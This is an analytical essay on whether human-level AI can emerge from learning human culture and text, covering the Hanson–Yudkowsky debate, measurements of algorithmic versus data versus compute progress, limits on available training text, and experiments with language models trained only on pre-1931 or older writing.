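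In 2010 the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing tools in ten island societies in Oceania. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Tool counts tracked population less closely in between, where Yap had 43 kinds with under 5,000 people and the Trobriand Islands had 19 with 8,000. Mark Collard and colleagues found that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depended on how risky their food supply was, not on population, so the effect of population size is still disputed. The broader point, that a society's abilities depend on what it manages to pass on, doesn't require toolkits to grow with population.

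### How much of this knowledge is digital

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, say that nearly all the information in text, pictures and film became digital around 2000. But some of what people know isn't recorded in those media. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay on an old debate about AI, lists skills that exist mostly in practice, such as swinging an axe, using an arc welder, calming a crying baby and running a large research team. Other knowledge consists of the economic and social relationships that keep a society working, and isn't in anyone's head.

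People who write about a skill also tend to record the result and leave out the attempts that led to it. Scientists rarely publish the versions of an experiment that failed, and managers who write books say little about how they decided whom to trust. Physical skills like using an axe matter little for AGI on most definitions, but running a research team and knowing which experiment to give up on do matter. The missing knowledge is a problem for the argument, though it is hard to say how big, since a good enough learner might work out some unwritten skills from the traces they leave in the record.

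### Content or architecture

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, argued on a shared blog about whether a single AI could improve itself quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world. They disagreed about what intelligence mostly consists of. Yudkowsky emphasised architecture, a good general design for thinking, while Hanson emphasised content, the large body of particular knowledge and habits that fills the design.

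Hanson wrote in *Shared AI Wins* (2008) that developers would need to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Yudkowsky asked whether a human baby gets raw data fed into the right architecture. Hanson replied that genes already prepare the baby to look for certain sorts of pattern, and that parents direct its attention and tell it a great deal. Yudkowsky expected a well-designed AI to need much less. He wrote in the same debate that a small group of programmers could teach it at first, and that electronic data would be enough after that.

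Yudkowsky's main evidence that a small improvement in design can bring an enormous return was the gap between chimpanzees and humans. *Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky, 2008) imagines two observers arguing about early humans before civilisation exists. The sceptic reasons that chimpanzees share 95% of the human genome, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas, which they aren't. Yudkowsky could offer only possible explanations for the gap, such as learning that compounds during childhood, or a single missing part that makes the difference between walking and flying.

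Culture explains the same gap without a great leap in design. Hanson (2011) argues in *Debating Yudkowsky* that culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough support for it. Language, free hands and wider ranges gave humans that support, and their knowledge then kept growing. Chimpanzees couldn't copy humans well enough to benefit. AI Impacts, a research group that later interviewed Hanson, reports that he thinks several modest improvements to the brain made language and culture possible. Both accounts predict that people will far outstrip chimpanzees, so the gap is not evidence for one over the other. The toddler experiment fits Hanson's account somewhat better, because the children were not ahead in every area.

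Language models have since supported part of each man's view. Hanson admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed in knowledge by hand as millions of logical statements. Yudkowsky thought it was hopeless, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that he was clearly right. One commenter on the essay thinks Hanson was right about human content, because today's most useful systems rely heavily on imitating human experts. But Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, which is close to what pretraining does. Models did inherit human content, as he expected, but through the kind of general learning method he had dismissed.

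The dispute also matters for predicting how sudden future progress might be. In a later exchange with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that a sharp shift in culture helped cause the human leap, and that AI training won't include such a shift because a model gets thousands of years of culture from the start. Yudkowsky answered that AI has advantages of its own, since developers can run more and more of an AI, while human brains can't be enlarged or joined together.

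### Whether copying the record is enough

Some critics compare culture to an internet protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages. A program can learn from records of internet traffic that one kind of packet always follows another without learning what the person at the keyboard wants. The critics argue that culture similarly runs on human brains, so a machine that copies the messages doesn't acquire the thinking that produced them. For example, they say a machine without logic won't acquire it by looking at mathematics papers.

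The strongest form of this argument, that a model can learn only the messages it is trained on, no longer looks tenable. A model trained on Othello moves learned to represent the board, which its data never showed, and language models have now proved theorems that mathematicians hadn't. A weaker form survives, because models trained on New York taxi routes show that a model can sometimes learn the messages without learning what they describe.

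Another objection is that the first people to count or plant crops had no record to copy, so human brains must be able to produce culture as well as absorb it. Byrnes takes the brain as proof that a better learning algorithm exists. *Limits to Learning* replies that no individual produced much of human culture. Large numbers of people tried things, nearly all of which failed, and the next generation copied the few that worked. On this account, even Einstein recombined existing work, including Maxwell's equations, Riemann's geometry and the Michelson-Morley experiment on the speed of light.

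This explains why discoveries are rare, but somebody still had to make each one, and the reply says little about how. It also limits what the record can do. If new knowledge comes from trying things in the world, then a model that has absorbed all existing knowledge has to start trying things too. *Limits to Learning* accepts this and expects it to slow AI down. It notes that AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, overtook centuries of human experience at Go within days, but only because playing against itself gave it almost unlimited data. (Models trained only on old text offer one way to check how far a learner can get beyond its sources.)

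### Libraries or agents

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, and her co-authors Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans largely accept what Henrich says about people but reject the conclusion about AI. They agree that learning from others may be the secret of human success. They think large models are the latest technology for doing it, after writing, print and internet search, and that it is a mistake to see the models as intelligent agents.

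They compare large models with markets. A price summarizes a vast amount of information about who makes a product, who wants it and what else they could do with their resources. Buyers can use the price without knowing any of this, and nobody supposes that the price is thinking. A large model is likewise an incomplete but useful summary of what people have written, which its users can search and rearrange. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing on thousands of earlier job applicants.

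People, by contrast, act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise them as evidence comes in and set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues argue that cultural technologies would be worthless without people who do these things, because there would be nothing new to pass on. They see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't one day do the same, but they say scaling won't turn a large model into such a machine. They expect models to be least accurate in situations that were rare or absent in the training data.

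One objection is that developers now run these models as agents, which make plans, use tools and keep working on long tasks. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 is especially hard to reconcile with the paper. The model had no instructions, so it had to act, form an idea of the rules and correct it, which a library catalogue can't do. Those abilities cover most of what Farrell and colleagues reserved for people and animals.

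*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) still calls it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making. The claim holds up best on self-motivation, since a person usually gives an AI agent its task. But a system can be very capable without choosing its own goals, so this is a weak reason to doubt that AGI could come from such models. A better reason is that the agents didn't learn to act from human culture alone, because developers also trained them with reinforcement learning. The agents' success is therefore evidence against comparing models to libraries, but it doesn't show that training on human culture was enough.

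## How much past progress came from data, architecture and computation

People trained language models on human writing for years before the models could do much with it. From 2012 to 2023, developers improved the training text, redesigned the networks and spent far more on computation. Supporters of each rival view credit a different change. Researchers have tried to separate the effects of the three changes by measuring how much computation each improvement saves.

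Researchers train an old method and a new one to the same loss, then divide the old method's computation by the new one's to get the new method's compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs 10¹⁸ FLOPs and the new one needs 2 × 10¹⁷, the gain is 5. Successive gains multiply, at least in theory, so researchers divide the credit in proportion to the logarithm of each gain. If two improvements each cut the computation needed by a factor of 10, the total gain is 100 and each gets half the credit.

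In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues applied this idea to hundreds of published models. They estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Training budgets grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period, so computation accounts for about three-fifths of the combined progress on a logarithmic scale. MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, reports that the share due to better methods shrank over time because budgets grew faster. But one critic argues that the team's estimate could be about ten times too high, because they relied on published models, and those with bigger budgets also tended to use better methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran experiments to find out which inventions could account for such a large reduction.

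### Reversing one improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues began with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million weights. They swapped one component at a time for an older or simpler version and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Component | What it does | Gain from the newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Sets how each unit responds to its input | 1.17× |
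| Position encoding | Marks the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Sets how the size of weight changes varies during training | under 1.05× |
| Normalisation | Keeps the network's internal numbers in a stable range | 1.87× |
| Optimiser | Turns each error signal into a change of weights | 1.67× |

If the gains multiplied, these improvements and the replacement of the LSTM, an older network, would together cut the computation needed by a factor of 21.7. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer directly with the LSTM, the saving was only 7.9×. They suggest that the parts of a network work best together. A Ford Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so testing it in a modern car would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Outside estimates for three improvements they didn't test, including better datasets,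 bring the total to about 76×, which is still almost 300 times smaller than 22,000×.

### Replacing the LSTM

An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads tokens one at a time and squeezes everything it has read into a summary of fixed size, so unlike a transformer it can't look back at individual tokens. To see whether the difference matters more in bigger runs, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million weights and transformers with up to 29 million. They subtracted an unavoidable loss of 1.9 and fitted a curve to what remained, where C is the training computation in FLOPs:

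- Transformer: 86.2 / C^0.093
- LSTM: 39.7 / C^0.067

The larger exponent means that the transformer's loss falls faster as the budget grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The exponents imply that every tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. Putting four older components back into the transformer lowered its exponent only slightly, to 0.089, so replacing them saves about the same proportion of computation at any scale.

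Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Gain | Share in log terms |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla's better balance of model size and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The total is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses an earlier version of the study, notes that the study extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485× to 35,860×. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave 6,930×, twice the later figure. The ranking is more reliable than the total because the first two rows of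 the table account for most of the progress throughout that range.

Both sides can use this result. Supporters of the architecture-led view can note that one new network design was credited with more progress than all the other improvements combined, and argue that another such design might do the same. Byrnes reads the history roughly this way in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, where he counts the transformer, plus perhaps another factor of 10 from changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018.

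Supporters of scaling can answer that the transformer's advantage was modest until training runs used more compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, all the improvements together reduce the compute needed by a factor of only about 20. Transformers also learned from the same sort of human text as LSTMs, with the same next-token objective, so the new design made human data more useful rather than replacing it.

The result is harder to reconcile with Gwern's suspicion that even older networks would have worked with enough computation. According to these curves, an LSTM trained with 2023 levels of computation would only match a transformer trained with 1/352 as much.

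A separate analysis of test scores, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), also finds that raising the best score mostly took more computation. The training computation of the top-scoring models rose nearly 5,000-fold, far more than the estimated gains from methods that everyone shared and from techniques private to one company. Those methods and techniques were much more important among the smallest models that reach a fixed score, where they greatly reduced the computation needed.

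### How much was better text

Gundlach and colleagues didn't vary the training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that forecasters call any progress that computation can't explain "algorithmic", and that much of it comes from better data. Epoch AI finds this plausible. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, have fairly similar designs, yet Epoch AI's best guess that efficiency improves 10× a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient. Over the same years, laboratories switched from raw web pages to text that they filter heavily and often generate with other models.

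Patel and Han (2026) made the most direct measurement in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of recipe and text. The recipes ranged from the one for GPT-2 to the one for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The text ranged from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had voted up, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a program to pick out the pages most likely to improve a model. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

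With 10¹⁹ FLOPs, switching to the newer text was equivalent to multiplying computation by 12.0, and switching to the newer recipes was equivalent to multiplying it by 3.7. On a log scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain. This split is rough, because multiplying the separate gains gives 44×, while upgrading both together improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. The results also depend on the choice of test. The Pile, which includes patents, code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because that material doesn't help on tests in ordinary English prose. UltraFineWeb's filter, by contrast, was designed to raise test scores.

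This is consistent with the finding about LSTMs, because Patel and Han's comparison starts in 2019, after transformers had become standard, and so leaves out the biggest architectural change. The two studies suggest that the switch to transformers dominated the gains up to 2023, and that after the switch, better text mattered more than changes to the network. Patel and Han caution that the second conclusion may hold only for small models. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad pages, while a large one may do better with more text, even if the average quality is lower. They also think many improvements to the network mattered because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that doesn't show up in small experiments.

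None of these comparisons completely isolates quality, because a better collection also covers different subjects. An experiment by Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), reported in *Introducing talkie*, comes closer because it compared two versions of the same works. Talkie is a model trained only on text from before 1931, all of which had to be transcribed from printed pages. Conventional scanning software often misreads old layouts. In a scanned page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "Emerald City" came out as "Emerald Cit4". Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained some models on scanned text and others on human transcriptions. For a given amount of computation, models trained on the scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently, averaged over 63 tests. Simple rules that deleted or repaired the most common errors raised this to about 70%.

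The words on the original pages were identical, so the whole gap comes from the quality of the transcription. This is good evidence for the data-led view's emphasis on the record. It also shows that the amount of usable human text isn't fixed, because better transcription would recover some of what is lost in a badly scanned archive. Levine and colleagues tried modern AI transcription, but it sometimes inserted modern facts, which would ruin a vintage model.

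### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public human text at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They counted only text good enough to train on, and allowed for using it more than once. They gave an 80% chance that training would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. In 2022, they had forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They revised that forecast after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than curated collections of books and papers, and that models can learn from the same text several times. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, keeps the same range for the stock and says that training runs could use it up before 2030.

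With 10²⁸ FLOPs for training, the best model has about 9 trillion weights and needs 183 trillion tokens, assuming six FLOPs per weight per token and Chinchilla's 20 tokens per weight. That is within the central estimate. A smaller model takes less computation to run but needs more text. The table shows the tokens required, in trillions, for three training budgets.

| Training budget | 20 tokens per weight | 100 tokens per weight | 2,000 tokens per weight |
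|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOPs | 58 | 129 | 577 |
| 10²⁸ FLOPs | 183 | 408 | 1,826 |
| 10²⁹ FLOPs | 577 | 1,291 | 5,774 |

Epoch AI expects the largest training runs to reach 10²⁹ FLOPs by 2030 if present trends continue. Even a compute-optimal run of that size would need nearly twice the estimated stock of public human text, for which the central estimate is 300 trillion tokens. Some models train on far more tokens per weight than is compute-optimal. The smallest of the open models described in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 3.7 billion weights and trained on 22 trillion tokens, or almost 6,000 per weight.

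DeepSeek trained its latest family of models, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on more than 32 trillion tokens. Training sets have grown by 2.7 times a year, and at that rate one of this size would pass 300 trillion tokens in a little over two years. New writing won't keep up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while the computation spent on pretraining quadruples each year.

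### Reading the same text again

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every token is new. Research from 2023, summarised in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), found that training for about four passes, or epochs, over the same text works almost as well as training on fresh text. Gains continued to about 16 passes and stopped at 40. In the formula fitted to those results, repetition can stop helping but never makes a model worse, although models trained too many times on a small collection start to memorise it and get worse on anything else.

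Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, added a penalty for this. If U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of extra passes, the simplest version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The first three terms are the usual formula, with repeated tokens counted as new. The last term is the penalty for overfitting, or learning the training text too closely. P is a constant found by experiment. The penalty doubles if the model is twice as large or makes twice as many extra passes over the text, and halves if there is twice as much unique text.

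Accounting for the penalty can favour a larger model trained for fewer passes over the data. For 500 million different tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the Chinchilla formula gives an optimum of 700 million weights and ten passes, while a fuller version of the new formula gives 2.2 billion weights and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models, and the larger one had a loss of 2.88, compared with 3.02 for the smaller. They also found that much stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, cuts the penalty by about 70%.

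Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated text by how much fresh text would have lowered the loss equally. In a second pass, each token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per weight, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per weight. Beyond roughly that point, their fitted curves predict that more computation on the same text makes the model worse, however it is divided between model size and passes. Repetition therefore multiplies the effective supply of text by a factor of a few, and the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes most of that gain.

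Better training methods might stretch the supply of text further. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on computation. They raised weight decay to as much as 30 times the usual setting, trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that standard methods would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best loss this approach could achieve. A single small model trained to copy a group of eight kept 83% of the group's benefit. If the same factor held for 300 trillion tokens, the shortage would not arrive until well into the 2030s on some assumptions, but this extrapolates the result to 1.5 million times as much text.

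### Text written by models

Developers can also have a model write new training text. The worry is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output lose variety and accuracy. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion weights on mixtures of ordinary web text and two kinds of synthetic text. One kind was web pages that a model had rephrased in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. The other was new textbook chapters.

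Training on rephrased web pages alone worked no better than training on ordinary web text. But a mixture of one-third rephrased pages and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster when the training set was large. Synthetic textbooks alone did clearly worse than web text, and some mixtures containing them showed the pattern that theories of model collapse predict. A bigger model didn't necessarily write better training text than one with about 8 billion weights. The benefit of synthetic text also looked smaller for larger models, so it may help frontier models less. Kang and colleagues tested only one generation of synthetic text, whereas the worst forecasts of collapse concern models trained repeatedly on each other's output.

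Rephrasing adds no facts about the world, so its benefit must come from making existing facts easier for models to learn. This improves data quality, much as talkie's cleaner transcriptions did. Synthetic text can add something new when a computer can check it, as with code that has to pass tests. Producing enough text is not an obstacle, since OpenAI's models were already generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or over 36 trillion a year. But checked solutions depend as much on the exercises and the checker as on human writing, so counting all their tokens as evidence for the data-led view would overstate its support. Epoch AI adds that images, audio and video might increase the stock of data tenfold or more, if models can learn as much from them.

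### What the past shares cannot predict

The measured rate of progress depends on which model is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of modern transformer every year with a growing budget and invents nothing. The developer's efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at each scale, but there is no such growth when the comparison is with an ordinary transformer. A forecaster who extended the 63% trend would be relying on new ideas that nobody had come up with. Gundlach's follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts progress at about 1.6× a year when data and model size stay fixed.

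The gains from data may not continue either. Most of the collections that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much better a selection can get. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers AI systems that speed up their own development, and concludes that data shortages would slow this process but not stop it.

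These studies also measure only pretraining, so they leave out reinforcement learning, which drove much of the progress after 2024. They also don't measure abilities that the older method could not have gained with any amount of computation. No one can estimate how often an advance like the transformer occurs from a record that contains only one. In the smallest experiments the transformer's advantage was under 8×, and Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some future design will look worse than today's until it is trained at scale.

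## Whether a model can go beyond what people have written

If language models could only rearrange what people have written, better training would bring them close to the limit of human knowledge but not past it. They would still be very useful, since no person has read more than a small fraction of what has been written. But they couldn't meet Hassabis's standard for AGI, which includes inventing new scientific theories.

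### Combinations, deductions and concepts

People who disagree about whether AI can be original often have different kinds of originality in mind.

A new combination joins ideas that people have already written down. One laboratory might publish a paper showing that a drug blocks a protein, while another links that protein to a disease the first never studied. Anyone who read both papers could suggest trying the drug against the disease. Models should be good at this, because their training text covers far more than any researcher has read.

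A long deduction from known assumptions can reach a conclusion that nobody knew before. The rules of chess determine which positions are winning, but for most positions nobody can tell just by knowing the rules. In the same way, the axioms of mathematics determine the answers to many questions that mathematicians have failed to answer for centuries.

A new concept lets people say things they had no way of saying before. An astronomer in 1850 could calculate how strongly the Sun pulls on Mercury, but could not have asked how much the Sun curves space and time, because no physical theory included that idea.

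The boundaries between these are blurry. Einstein combined existing work, and the proof of a hard theorem may depend on a definition invented along the way. As a rough test, a concept is new if an expert who knew the whole literature could not have stated the key idea in the terms already available.

### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

Tom Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, thinks LLMs can make deductions but can't form the kind of new concepts physics needs. His test case in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) is general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, in which matter curves space and time and falling objects follow the straightest paths available.

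Einstein once drew scientific discovery as a cycle in which a scientist starts from experience, jumps to a set of axioms, deduces their consequences and checks these against experience. Zahavy matches the parts of this cycle to three types of reasoning that the philosopher Charles Peirce distinguished. Someone who knows that rain makes streets wet and hears that it rained can deduce that the street is wet. Someone who has seen many wet streets on rainy days can arrive at the rule by induction. Someone who knows the rule and sees a wet street can guess that it rained, which is abduction, or reasoning to an explanation. Zahavy is interested in harder cases, where abduction has to come up with a new rule, as in Einstein's jump from experience to axioms.

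The argument then rules out the alternatives. Induction can't explain general relativity, Zahavy says, because physicists had almost no errors to learn from. In Newton's theory, a falling body obeys

mᵢ × a = m_g × g

where mᵢ is its inertial mass (how hard it is to accelerate), m_g is its gravitational mass (how strongly gravity pulls on it), a is its acceleration and g is the strength of gravity. If the two masses are equal, they cancel and everything falls at the same rate. Newton confirmed this to one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later did so to one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A program that learned by reducing its prediction errors would have found them close to zero already, so nothing would have pushed it towards a new theory of space and time. It would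 more likely have added Vulcan.

Deduction can't explain the discovery either, because it needs axioms to start from. Zahavy concedes that, once it has them, deduction can do much of the rest. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had almost the right equations, but rejected them after concluding, wrongly, that they didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein took two years to correct the mistake. Zahavy thinks a modern LLM, given Einstein's physical assumptions, could plausibly find such an error and derive the theory.

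Tests of physics reasoning support this concession. Physicists at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that six widely used tests had marked wrong, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). Only 12 were real physics errors by the models. The rest were marked wrong because of problems such as faulty questions and bad reference answers. Leading models had scored as low as 30%, and scored as high as 94% after the physicists fixed the questions.

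That leaves abduction, which Einstein's work on gravity illustrates. In 1907 he realized that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity, which he called the happiest thought of his life. He also imagined a physicist in a sealed box that is accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor reaches them all at the same time, so they seem to fall at the same rate whatever they weigh, just as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, which physicists call the equivalence principle.

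Zahavy holds that Einstein made the jump by imagining physical sensations, and cites Einstein's remark that words seemed to play no role in his thinking. Because an LLM has no sensations to imagine, Zahavy concludes that it is "structurally incapable" of the jump, and proposes giving AI a simulated world in which it can act. The system must be able to cut an elevator's cable and see what happens, not just watch a video of the elevator.

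### Where the argument is weak

The claim that nothing pushed physicists towards a new theory depends on counting only failed predictions as errors. Newton's gravity acted across empty space, while the newer theory of electromagnetism worked through fields. Zahavy says that this clash motivated Einstein, and that an AI could plausibly spot such contradictions in the literature, much as it spots bugs in code. Newton's theory also didn't explain why inertial and gravitational mass were equal to within one part in a billion. A system that looked for contradictions and unexplained coincidences would therefore have had reasons to seek a new theory.

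Planetary positions are only a small part of the text that LLMs learn to predict. The text also includes physicists' complaints about each other's theories, so a model could learn that something was wrong with Newtonian gravity even if Newton's equations predicted nearly every observation.

The inference that a system without sensations couldn't make the discovery because Einstein imagined sensations is weaker still. His recollections are evidence of how one person made the discovery, but they don't rule out other ways of making it. The thought experiment fits into a few sentences of ordinary prose, and the fact it relies on, that all bodies fall alike, had been in print for centuries.

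Zahavy also treats the ARC puzzles, an earlier series from the makers of ARC-AGI-3, as a test of abduction, because each puzzle gives only a few examples and no instructions. The paper came out in January 2026, eight months before GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which also requires the player to work out hidden rules. That score makes it hard to maintain that language models have no mechanism for abduction at all. Zahavy could still make the narrower and more defensible claim that the rules of a small game come from familiar ideas, while Einstein had to go beyond them.

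Some conceptual changes might be routine enough to program. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) turns four of them into computer procedures, such as dropping a quantity that makes no observable difference, or inferring that an unseen quantity exists because the inputs and outputs don't balance. In one simulation, the program inferred a missing charge of 1.192, when the true value was 1.200, but the researchers had built the simulated system to contain the answer. The procedure for simplifying a system's description found nothing worthwhile when they tried it on published examples of chaotic systems.

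The same experiments show how easily an automated scientist could accept a useless description of a system. A good simplified description should predict its own future, so the researchers tested one that replaces every state of a system with zero. It predicts perfectly because zero always follows zero, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems despite containing no information about them. A further test, which checked whether the description preserved measurable facts about the system, eliminated it every time.

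Zahavy's doubts about induction have better support. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article that draws on reporting in *Nature*, describes an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues. They gave a model simulated planets that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, but the laws of gravity it inferred were all wrong and differed between planetary systems. Like the models trained on New York driving directions, it learned to predict without learning the simple rule behind the data.

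### Models that have read only old text

It is hard to test whether a current model could have discovered relativity, because it was trained on thousands of descriptions of relativity. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) notes that telling a model to act as if it lived in the past doesn't reliably keep later knowledge out of its answers. Researchers have therefore begun to train vintage models, which learn only from text written before a chosen year.

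Hassabis proposed the best-known test of this kind at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He would train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did four years later. (Byrnes asks a similar question about a model that has never seen linear algebra.)

Talkie, whose scanned training text caused many problems, is the largest serious attempt so far. Levine and colleagues trained the 13-billion-weight model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents, scientific journals and court cases. They also trained a "modern twin" on recent web pages, using the same design and the same amount of computation. Comparing the two shows what difference the training text makes.

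On average, Talkie does worse than its twin. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 closes about half of the gap, and the two models do about equally well on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Levine and colleagues suspect that bad scans and a different mix of subjects explain the rest of the gap.

In their most interesting experiment, they asked Talkie to write programs in Python, a language that appeared six decades after Talkie's training text ends. They put several Python functions in the prompt as examples, gave the model a new problem and let it try 100 times. Every correct solution was either a single line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small edit to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoder by copying that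 function and changing a plus sign to a minus.

This tiny change was correct, and it suggests that Talkie had learned something about what it means to undo an operation. It counts as a new combination, since the code came from the prompt and the idea of an inverse was in the old books. Larger vintage models did better than smaller ones, but the improvement was slow, and the modern models, which were trained on code, did far better.

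Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained Machina Mirabilis, a model with 3.3 billion weights, on about 22 billion tokens from before 1900. Hla then described observations that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity, and asked the model to explain them. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Einstein explained it by proposing that light arrives in separate packets of energy. According to 张, the model once answered that light breaks up into a multitude of independent pulses, which is surprisingly close to Einstein's explanation. But it never developed the idea, and most of its answers failed. It usually imitated the style of old physics books without relating the observations to each other.

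TypewriterLM's training text ends in 1913, close to Hassabis's date. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained the model, which has 7.24 billion weights, on about two and a half passes through 54 billion tokens of text. They tested it and other models on ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren that are unrelated to the ARC-AGI games. Most questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25%.

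| Model | Text up to | Weights | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis (listed as GPT-1900) | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

### Why the 1911 test hasn't really taken place

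Machina Mirabilis did no better than guessing on the harder school science questions. Some of those questions are unfair to a model limited to what was known in 1900, but a person who did this badly would be unlikely to discover relativity. Its failure is therefore very little evidence about whether a capable model could go beyond its sources.

Talkie is better but still small. Its training took about 2 × 10²² FLOPs by the usual rule of thumb, roughly a fifteenth of what GPT-3 needed in 2020. It does poorly even on questions about its own era. On knowledge questions in *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, two versions of Talkie scored 20 and 23, while the current models Gemini 3.7 Flash and Kimi K3 scored 98 and 94. Qwen2.5 7B, an older modern model with about half as many weights as Talkie, scored only 26, so size probably explains much of Talkie's poor performance.

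The obvious remedy is a bigger model. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training one at the level of GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. In September, a survey by Yakura and colleagues still described the 13-billion-weight Talkie as one of the largest vintage models. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. By comparison, DeepSeek-V4 was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. A 1911 cutoff would leave even less text than Talkie's cutoff does.

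Hassabis's test therefore mixes two questions: whether a model can go beyond its sources, and whether today's training methods can produce a good physicist from so little text. If a vintage model failed, a supporter of scaling could always say it was too small, and there may never be enough text from before 1911 to prove them wrong. Someone who believes in a better learning algorithm would say that needing more text is the problem, because Einstein managed with far less reading.

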